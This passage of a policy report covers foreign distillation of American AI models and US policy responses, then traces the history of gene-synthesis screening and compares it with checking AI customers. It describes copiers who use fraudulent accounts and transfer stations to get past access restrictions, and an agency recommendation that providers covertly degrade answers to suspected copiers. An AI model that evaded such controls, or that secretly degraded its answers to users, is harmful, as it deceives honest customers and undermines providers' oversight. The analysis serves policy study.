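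Even the strictest of these rules limits only chips and computing power. A Chinese developer now finds it harder to rent an American chip in Malaysia, but the main barrier to buying answers from a model that runs on those chips is still the provider's own policy.

### The White House memorandum and the agencies' advice

On 23 April 2026, the White House sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to tell AI companies about foreign copying campaigns, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties and created no duties for AI companies.

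The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

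The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three defences for AI companies. They should look for suspicious accounts, including new ones that immediately use as much as their plan allows. They should subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. They should also compare records with other model providers and cloud companies, since copiers spread their requests across many services.

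The second recommendation is risky. Most of the changes Jiang tested barely affected the student. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. If the provider blocked the request instead, the customer would at least know that something was wrong.

Comparing records is more promising, because a campaign that looks small to each company may look large when they combine what they have seen. But AI companies are competitors, and their lawyers worry that exchanging information could break antitrust law. Just Security argues that sharing limited information about attacks would probably be legal, but that companies will hold back without clearer guidance. The US government solved a similar problem in cybersecurity with a policy statement in 2014 and a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about threats.

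### H.R. 8283

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that copy closed American models, and the operators of fraudulent account networks that help them. It would also create a public list of attackers. Officials would have to vote on export restrictions for the identified companies, and the president could freeze those companies' American assets.

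The bill, as introduced, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The copier must also get around an access restriction, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. The bill sets no minimum number of exchanges, so a thousand could count as an attack, just as 151 million would.

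Under this definition, any foreign person or organisation that carries out such an attack becomes an "entity of concern", whether or not it is Chinese. A German university that trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could qualify, but an American university doing the same would not, because the category includes only foreigners. The bill exempts training that the model's owner permits, so the owner's terms would help determine which foreign research could lead to sanctions.

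Officials could infer a copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests, coordination between accounts, and whether the requests fit another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same evidence. Honest customers can also show some of these signs, and wrongly sanctioning one does far more damage than wrongly blocking a request.

The definition may also be too narrow to cover the trade in transcripts. It refers to "querying", but a developer that buys stored conversations from a transfer station never sends the American model a request. The transfer station could still count as a "fraudulent account network provider" if it knowingly gives entities of concern access that the model provider's location rules forbid.

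The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. Just Security reports that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. The Center for Data Innovation agrees in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (July 2026) that existing laws are probably too weak against large, state-linked campaigns, but it wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

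The required assessment could be the most useful part. It would have to describe the copiers' methods and the damage they caused, and Just Security expects it to examine how much each company's development depends on distillation. The government would have to report the findings to Congress in unclassified form, although it could put its best evidence in a classified annex.

### The Entity List and China's response

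The Commerce Department can act without a new law. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations on its Entity List. Just Security proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list, with a presumption that the department will refuse the licences. Sanctions on individual executives and account brokers would follow, then a freeze on the companies' American assets if the copying continued. The escalation is gradual to give the companies a reason to stop.

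Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the government had still not listed any developer of Chinese open-weight models over distillation. On 23 November, the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other Southeast Asian entities, but Megaspeed had been under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

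Zhipu's experience suggests that listing a company does not stop it from copying. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for its role in military modernisation, but Anthropic still counted millions of exchanges from the company in the summer of 2026. A listing makes chips harder to buy, but it does not close fraudulent accounts. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing.

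China's threat of countermeasures helps explain the administration's caution. Punishing American AI developers directly would achieve little, because they sell almost nothing in China. Just Security considers limits on critical minerals the more serious option, since China has used them before and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Such limits could interrupt supplies to manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

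Congress is also considering limits on what the government may buy. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. According to Zhou, the ban would also cover models "substantially derived" from those models, including by distillation. The frontier safety laws do not take into account which model a new one was distilled from.

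This could affect American companies too. The Defense Department would have to decide whether Inkling, a Thinking Machines model whose early development used answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, is substantially derived from Kimi. To decide, it would need to know how much those answers contributed, and nobody can yet answer that question about Claude and Kimi.

### Terms of use and copyright

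Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the companies' main legal tool against it is their contracts with customers. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A customer who accepts the terms and then trains a competing model on the output has probably broken a contract.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. A developer that buys transcripts from a reseller, or collects answers that users have posted online, may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider could sue the reseller if it could find the people behind the false names. Even if the provider won a judgment against a Chinese developer, it would be hard to enforce, because the company may have few assets in the United States.

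Copyright would bind people who never agreed to a contract, but AI companies probably don't own the copyright in their models' answers. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright does not protect purely machine-generated material, and a federal appeals court held two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a copyrighted work must have a human author. OpenAI's terms also give the customer any rights OpenAI might have in the output. In a stored transcript, copyright is most likely to protect the customer's own writing.

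It is also unclear whether systematically extracted answers can be trade secrets, which Just Security calls a novel question. Ordinary answers seem to be poor candidates because providers sell them to anyone who asks. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because providers work to keep it secret.

Computer-fraud law fits the reported campaigns more closely, because the copiers used false credentials to get past access restrictions. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone owns the answers. They could charge people in China but would have little chance of bringing them to court, so Just Security prefers export restrictions and sanctions, which do not require an arrest.

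### The case for letting American developers distil

Some people, including Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, argue that American developers of open-weight models should be free to distil. H.R. 8283 targets foreigners, so it would not stop them, but providers' terms forbid it. Congress could make such terms unenforceable against American developers, or providers could drop them.

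The strongest reason is that the present rules mainly restrain companies that obey them. A Chinese developer can hide behind a transfer station, while an American start-up that did the same would risk a lawsuit and its reputation. The start-up can instead train on answers from a Chinese open-weight model. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, an American company that trains on answers from Moonshot's Kimi may be learning partly, and indirectly, from Claude. Under the Senate's defence bill, it could then lose military customers for having used a Chinese model to train its own.

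AI companies' objections to copying also raise a question of fairness. Just Security acknowledges that American AI companies trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, which makes it awkward for them to object when others train on their models' output. One difference is that an imitation model may compete directly with the model it copies, whereas a novelist does not usually compete with a chatbot across its whole business. But the cases are similar enough that a court or legislature might ask why AI companies deserve more protection than writers got.

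However, AI companies spend billions of dollars on training and expect to earn the money back by selling access to their models. If any American rival could legally train on those models' answers and give away the result, the companies would have less reason to build the next model, or would sell access to fewer people. American open-weight developers can also train on the answers of other models, including OpenAI's own GPT-oss models.

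Legal distillation also raises a safety objection. A new American open-weight model would be as hard to recall as a Chinese one, and anyone could remove its refusals. Legal distillation could produce many more such models that fall below every compute threshold for frontier duties. But a developer that distils openly can tell regulators which teacher model it used and submit its own model for testing before release, which a covert copier has reason to avoid.

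A licence could keep some of these benefits. A provider might sell permission to train on its model's answers if the developer agrees to test the resulting model and keep certain dangerous abilities out of an open release. H.R. 8283 exempts training that the owner has authorised. But few providers will want to license a direct competitor, so American open-weight developers would probably get such terms only if Congress required providers to offer them.

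## How gene synthesis was governed as its price collapsed

The laws that cover frontier AI are less than three years old. Governments have had much longer to respond to cheap synthetic DNA. Scientists first made an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, but the United States did not issue a screening policy with penalties until November 2026. Over that period, the price of a synthetic gene fell by about 99%, and the companies that sell DNA did most of the screening to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers.

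### The price of a gene

DNA has two matching strands of chemical units called bases or nucleotides. Each base pairs with one on the opposite strand, so companies usually quote the price of a gene per base pair.

In 2002, the DNA for the first synthetic virus cost more than $10 per nucleotide, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. By 2014, the supplier GenScript was charging $0.34 per base pair, a price Rob Carlson discusses in *On DNA and Transistors*. The American manufacturer Elegen advertised prices from $0.15 in March 2025 and cut them to $0.07 ten months later. The last column of the table shows the cost of a 1,500-base-pair gene at each price.

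| Date | Product | Price per base or base pair | Gene of 1,500 base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | DNA for the first synthetic virus | more than $10 | more than $15,000 |
| 2014 | GenScript's genes | $0.34 | $510 |
| March 2025 | Elegen's lowest list price | $0.15 | $225 |
| January 2026 | Elegen's lowest list price | $0.07 | $105 |

The price fell about 30-fold in the first 12 years and about fivefold in the next 12. The comparison is rough because the products differ and the lowest list prices leave out difficult sequences. Carlson also thinks GenScript's $0.34 is too high unless it counts both strands, which would make it $0.17 per base. But other sources also show that the price has fallen more slowly in recent years. Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* says the price slid gradually over the last decade to between €0.10 and €0.30 per nucleotide. Elegen's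 $0.07 is not unusual now, since GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis & DNA Synthesis Services* advertises the same price.

Some published figures show a much steeper fall. The paper that gives the 2002 price says DNA has since become more than a thousand times cheaper, which would put it below one cent. That is true of oligonucleotides (oligos), the short single strands that manufacturers join to make genes, but finished genes have become only about 140 times cheaper since 2002. In synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, Carlson reports claimed prices of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for oligos made in tiny volumes on chips. World Science Scholars' *The Synthetic Biology Revolution Summary* gives $4 per base in 2003 and $0.04 in 2015, but the 2015 price is lower than what Elegen charges for genes today, so it probably refers to a different product.

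Carlson writes in a 2022 post on synthesis.cc that companies have frequently sold DNA for less than it cost them to make. Part of the fall in price may therefore reflect losses that investors covered rather than cheaper production.

### Poliovirus, smallpox and horsepox

The 2002 virus was poliovirus, which three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built from commercially available DNA and published genetic data. It paralysed or killed mice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, point out that this did not surprise virologists. Researchers had sequenced the virus in 1981 and soon produced infectious virus from a DNA copy, but they had made that copy from natural virus, which the Stony Brook team did not need. Eckard Wimmer, one of the three, called the work a warning that terrorists could make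 biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

In December 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law covers any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. DNA manufacturers worried that this might include the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The law did not require them to check what they were selling.

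In June 2006, *The Guardian* showed how little some DNA suppliers checked their orders. A reporter used an invented company name to order a piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. The piece was harmless, containing 78 of the virus's roughly 185,000 base pairs (0.04%), and the reporter had taken scientists' advice on keeping the risk low. The story still embarrassed the industry because it reported that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

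Many virologists still thought nobody could synthesize smallpox itself, because viruses in its family have very large genomes. In January 2018, the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published a synthesis of horsepox, which belongs to the same family but is not regulated by any government. This prompted the US government to start reviewing its screening guidance, which was then eight years old. By then many more people could do such work. The number with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands, according to an estimate in the paper that gives the 2002 price.

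None of these events was an attack, and experts still disagree about how much they prove. Some researchers argue that making a virus takes practical skill that nobody can learn from a published sequence. Others point out that many pathogens are easier to obtain in other ways. Epstein and colleagues describe three groups of experts. One considers screening largely for show, since most laboratories already have safety oversight. Another thinks it could prevent an engineered pandemic. The third values it mainly as protection for the industry, which a disaster involving commercial DNA could ruin.

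### What happens to an order

Suppose a laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 base pairs. Before making it, the company checks both the sequence and the customer.

Software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which help make a regulated pathogen or toxin dangerous. It checks every stretch of a given length, called the screening window. The order contains 1,301 overlapping stretches with a window of 200 and 1,451 with a window of 50. Different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, so the software also translates the order into proteins and compares those.

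Many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, and comparing shorter stretches of DNA produces more accidental matches. The US guidance of 2010 addressed this with a "best match" rule, which says a company should investigate a stretch of DNA if its closest match in the public databases is a regulated pathogen or toxin. The rule reduces false alarms, but it misses dangerous sequences from organisms that no government regulates.

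If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it, because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Under the first protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, the expert could accept the order, reject it, or accept it after further checks on the customer.

The company also verifies who the customer is. It checks the name against sanctions lists and looks for warning signs, such as an odd delivery address or a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the company asks how the customer plans to use it and whether the customer's institution does that kind of research. If doubts remain, an American company can contact the FBI.

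Finally, the company keeps records. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping them for eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring charges for illegal possession of biological agents. Investigators can also use them to trace an order after something has gone wrong.

Screening can expose customers' unpublished designs to outsiders, and a public list of the most dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them.

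### How companies came to write the first rules

Companies began screening orders before anyone told them to. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it agreed to test a screening program called Blackwatch. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a much broader system in which companies would screen every order, governments would license DNA synthesisers, and a central clearinghouse would look for related orders placed with different companies.

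In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended common screening standards and proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that met them. The government did not adopt that proposal at the time. A working group it set up in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update more easily than a law and which needed no new regulator.

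The industry first tried to coordinate in 2006, when seven companies formed a group. The group agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A group of German companies then drafted a code under which experts would review doubtful orders. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper method with no human review. Software would check each order against a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences. Critics said this would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and by September its supporters had withdrawn the proposal.

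GeneArt and DNA2.0 then founded the IGSC with three other firms on 19 November 2009. Its protocol required human review, much like the German code it competed with. The weaker proposal lost, although competition between the two groups could have lowered standards. Epstein and colleagues suggest that companies also wanted sensible rules in place before an accident or attack led to bad ones.

Eight days later, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its own guidance, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and the final version in October 2010. The guidance covered double-stranded DNA and set a screening window of 200 base pairs. Companies had asked for an official database of dangerous sequences, but the department said this was not yet technically possible. A National Academies study the same year found that scientists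 could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous.

The guidance was voluntary, but a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread. It also noted that federally funded researchers bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that requiring them to use compliant suppliers would give companies a strong reason to screen. The advisory board had proposed such a requirement in 2006.

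### From guidance to a condition of funding

The review that followed the horsepox paper stalled in 2018, restarted in 2020 and produced new guidance in October 2023, which was still voluntary. It covers RNA and single strands as well as double-stranded DNA, and reduces the screening window to 50 nucleotides. It defines sequences of concern by what they do, so sequences from unregulated organisms can count. It also covers makers of DNA synthesisers, resellers and customers. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the office responsible for the guidance, says all parties should keep records when they transfer sequences of concern.

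Concern about AI finally led the government to tie research funding to screening. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told federal agencies to make their grantees buy from companies that screened. The White House published a two-stage framework for this in 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, companies would have had to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides from 26 April 2025. From 13 October 2026, the minimum length would have fallen to 50 nucleotides, and companies would also have had to look for short orders that belonged together.

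The framework's enforcement was weak because companies only had to declare that they complied. They could also choose their own screening software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained to providers. The standards institute NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were supposed to develop ways of checking, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

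On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they did not know which rules applied. Some thought the 2023 guidance was back in force, and others thought the framework had abolished it.

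The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

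The largest change is in how the government will check compliance. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screening services and test them with simulated attacks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also uses the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

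However, the requirements take effect in stages and reach full force only in October 2027. Stanford biologist Drew Endy told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. But he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

### Where the rules stand

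In October 2024, the British government published guidance that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It asks suppliers to verify every customer and to have repeat customers update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that it has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

The European Commission went further in December 2025 with its proposed Biotech Act, which would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. National authorities would audit companies according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

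Two bills in the US Congress would also cover the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would require all companies selling to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would only support voluntary standards, according to the summary in the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

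| Rule | Who has to screen | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol, version 3 | member companies | condition of membership | in use since 2024 |
| US guidance, 2023 | all suppliers | voluntary | 2026 policy will replace parts of it |
| US framework, 2024 | suppliers to federally funded researchers | condition of funding | replaced |
| US policy, 2026 | suppliers to federally funded researchers | condition of funding, with penalties | full force in October 2027 |
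| S. 3741 | all suppliers to US customers | would be law | in Congress |
| UK guidance, 2024 | all UK suppliers | voluntary | in use |
| EU Biotech Act | all businesses that make or sell in the EU | would be law | adoption expected in 2027 |

Existing laws give companies some reason to screen. The United States restricts who may possess the complete genomes of certain viruses, and export rules cover some genetic material from dangerous organisms. A company that ships such DNA to the wrong person may break the law, even though no law requires it to screen. Orders for fragments often fall outside these restrictions.

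### Tests of the software and of the companies

A gene synthesis company can ship a dangerous sequence even if its screening program can recognise it, because the company may not use the program properly or may trust the customer. Researchers have therefore tested the software and the companies separately, with very different results.

In the best-known test of companies, in 2023, Edison, Toner and Esvelt sought DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including 12 members of the IGSC, were willing to provide the fragments.

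The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT and that its members had screened the sequences and the customer correctly. The reply is partly fair, because screening is supposed to let legitimate researchers buy what they need, and the test can't show how the same companies would have treated a stranger. But the figure of 36 out of 38 doesn't distinguish companies that recognised the sequences and trusted MIT from companies that noticed nothing. A better test, run with the authorities' consent, would have customers with different credentials order the same sequences.

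Tests of screening software have been more encouraging. In 2025, NIST sent developers a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. When a tool's classification differed from NIST's, it was usually the only tool that differed, often because its developer defined a sequence of concern differently.

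NIST's test measured baseline performance on known kinds of sequence. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team that included Microsoft researchers and DNA manufacturers, reported a harder test in *Science*. They used AI to design variants of dangerous proteins, and some screening tools missed them. They then worked with the tools' developers on a software patch, after which the tools missed about 3%. The team did not make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful.

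In a 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* tested four patched tools on much shorter pieces of AI-designed sequences. Two of the four reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which is better than the standard in the 2024 framework. The other two improved after an upgrade.

| Test | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2023 | 38 companies | 36 willing to supply |
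| NIST, 2025 | screening tools, known sequences | each flagged over 95% |
| Wittmann and colleagues, 2025 | patched tools, AI-designed proteins | missed about 3% |
| Follow-up, 2026 | four patched tools, pieces down to 50 nucleotides | two reliable, two better after an upgrade |

The software results show that developers can fix a weakness quickly once someone reports it, but they give little indication of how many companies have installed the patch. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 study and found that screening methods and sensitivity varied between companies, which they attributed to a lack of standardised oversight. The new American policy should help, because NIST will test suppliers as well as screening tools.

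Even good screening software will miss a dangerous sequence if nobody knows it is dangerous. The 2010 and 2023 guidance covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism, whether or not it did harm. The 2024 framework narrowed this to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. That reduces false alarms, but it relies on published evidence about what each gene does. NIST will face the same problem with its new list, and will also have to deal with AI tools that can design proteins unlike any on a list.

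### Companies outside the consortium

The IGSC can set rules only for its members. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the large suppliers usually screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. The count also gives small firms and market leaders equal weight, so the share of DNA that goes unscreened is probably smaller than the share of companies that don't screen.

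Zakaria and colleagues argue that many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen orders because their governments have not yet considered the subject. China, which has a large market, has no national screening guidance either, though two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, participate in the IGSC. American rules could affect suppliers abroad, because the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign companies may start screening to keep their American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders, since a foreign supplier that screens its American orders may screen the rest too.

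That estimate assumes that companies won't run two systems, one for customers under American rules and one for everybody else. The new policy encourages companies to screen all orders but doesn't require it, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. About a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States is done without federal funding. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the test of 38 companies, hopes that suppliers will choose to screen customers without federal funding too.

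Screening still falls short of the targets set by the funder Sentinel Bio. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax. That will be harder once the US government publishes a list of approved suppliers, although researchers need the list to follow the rules.

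### The cost of checking a cheap product

Better chemistry and automation have made DNA cheaper to produce, but reviewing an unusual order still takes an expert's time. If reviewing a flagged order for a 1,500-base-pair gene cost $30, an invented figure, the review would equal 0.2% of what the customer paid at the 2002 price, 6% at GenScript's 2014 price, and 29% at Elegen's current price.

By 2009, the falling price of DNA had already made human review hard to afford, which was part of the appeal of the automatic method that GeneArt and DNA2.0 proposed that year. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, companies reported that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligos. They also had trouble finding experts who could judge the results.

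Most orders don't need a review, so the average cost per order is much lower than in the example. SecureDNA and an international group called IBBIS also now offer free screening software. But a company that skips screening still saves money, and that saving matters more as DNA prices fall. According to the preamble to the new American policy, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

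This helps explain why major American manufacturers support a law that would cover every supplier. A universal rule would impose the same cost on their competitors. It could also give large manufacturers an unfair advantage, because they can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench the existing leaders. They suggest certified outside screening services, so that small manufacturers would not have to build their own systems.

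The government could also reduce costs by maintaining one official list of dangerous sequences, so each company doesn't have to decide for itself. Companies asked for this in 2010 and again in 2020. The 2026 policy gives the job to NIST.

### DNA printers in the laboratory

Provider screening depends on customers having to order DNA from a company. A benchtop synthesiser lets them make it in their own laboratory, much as a downloaded model runs without its developer's servers. In 2004, Church proposed licensing such machines, and a 2007 report by biotechnology and policy researchers also treated their owners as a possible target for government intervention. But US guidance did not cover the manufacturers until 2023.

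Checking who buys a machine is not enough, because laboratories sell old machines and several people may use the same one. The 2023 guidance therefore recommended that manufacturers build screening into the machine, record what it makes and track who uses it. Companies that commented on the draft had asked how a manufacturer could do this once the machine had left the factory.

The new American policy partly addresses this. A machine sold under it must not run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it. The machine may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. Using a benchtop machine would then be more like ordering from a company, because each job would be checked before the DNA is made.

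The requirement doesn't apply to machines that laboratories already own. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back older machines or accept them as trade-ins. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries that the many older machines will remain open to misuse, 王 reports. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without synthesising it, so even perfect control over these machines would leave other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

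### Twenty-five years to a binding rule

The table compares the main steps with the synthetic poliovirus of 2002.

| Step | Date | Years after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium adopts a voluntary protocol | 2009 | 7 |
| US government issues voluntary guidance | 2010 | 8 |
| GenScript charges $0.34 per base pair, about 30 times less than the 2002 price | 2014 | 12 |
| US funding condition reaches full force | October 2027 | 25 |
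| EU adopts a law for all suppliers | expected in 2027 | 25 |
| US adopts a law for all suppliers | no date | – |

Companies began screening orders voluntarily while the price of gene synthesis was still falling steeply. A binding American rule will arrive about 13 years after most of that fall, and almost 18 years after the IGSC's protocol. It will apply only to federally funded researchers and the companies that want to sell to them.

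Officials had the idea of a funding condition by December 2006, when their own advisory board proposed one, almost 21 years before the current condition takes full effect. Voluntary screening probably reduced the pressure to act, since the largest companies were already doing much of what a law would have required. A law was also harder to pass because people disagreed about the danger and because dangerous sequences were difficult to define.

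Federal interest in DNA screening has grown quickly since AI became part of the debate. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. But most of the 18 were reports, letters, strategies and bills, and the one framework that would have imposed duties lasted less than a year after its final version came out.

A future president can also revise or withdraw the new policy without Congress. NTI therefore wants a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. If S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 don't pass before the current Congress ends, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

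## What DNA screening suggests for AI, and where the comparison fails

A DNA company can check the order and the customer before delivering anything because most customers still need a company to make the DNA. An AI developer can check requests and customers in much the same way, as long as customers can reach its model only through an API.

AI developers could screen their customers, as DNA companies do, to keep people from misusing or copying dangerous models. Alternatively, governments could expect copies to spread and put checks at later steps that an attacker can't avoid, such as buying DNA. The history of gene synthesis supports later checks more than it supports screening AI customers, because requests to an AI model lack several features that make DNA orders easy to check.

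### Who can refuse a customer

| | Gene synthesis | AI model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | more than 700 suppliers | a few leading developers and the cloud companies that sell their models |
| What they check | the sequence and the customer | requests, answers and accounts |
| Whether one request reveals the danger | often, if the sequence is on a list | sometimes for misuse, rarely for copying |
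| Whether a customer can split the work | yes, but the pieces must fit together | yes, in almost any way |
| What the customer keeps | DNA with one sequence | answers that can train a model for many tasks |
| Who pays for the checks | suppliers, and customers through prices | developers, and honest customers through false alarms |

AI should be easier to control than DNA synthesis because it has so few leading developers. Refusing a customer should also be more effective, because someone Anthropic turns away has to use a different and perhaps weaker model, while someone a DNA supplier turns away can get the same gene from a careless competitor. But that advantage lasts only until another model catches up.

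DNA companies can check who their customers are more easily than AI providers can, because the finished DNA has to go to a physical address. An AI provider answers within seconds and sends its output to an internet address, which a transfer station can disguise.

A physical address helps only if the company checks it. Staff at the think tank IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their coworking office, and nobody asked them any questions, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*.

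Customer checks suit AI best in specialised fields. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose them for AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure. They argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They modelled their scheme on banks' checks against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for users, and providers would monitor how people use the tools.

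Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own records, and now thinks the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. In one case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, saying the awas to find new painkillers and other medicines. The same work could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic's biology filter let most of it through, because the filter targets information that would help novices make known weapons and can't detect an expert's intent.

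Those programmes would also have to identify the person using the account. Anthropic found a reseller sharing one account among more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's identity would have identified only the reseller. DNA companies have the same problem, which is why the 2023 US guidance covers resellers too.

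Biology laboratories are used to this kind of checking, but it would be a much heavier burden on everyone who asks a model for help with code. Coding is also one of the abilities copiers want most.

### Requests that look harmless

Screening software can often recognise a dangerous gene from a single order, because the danger is in the sequence itself. But a request for an AI model to fix a bug looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or from someone collecting the model's answers to train an imitation.

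Some harmful uses of AI are just as hard to recognise. Anthropic describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and a single exchange did not show that the company was deceiving its users and charging them for it.

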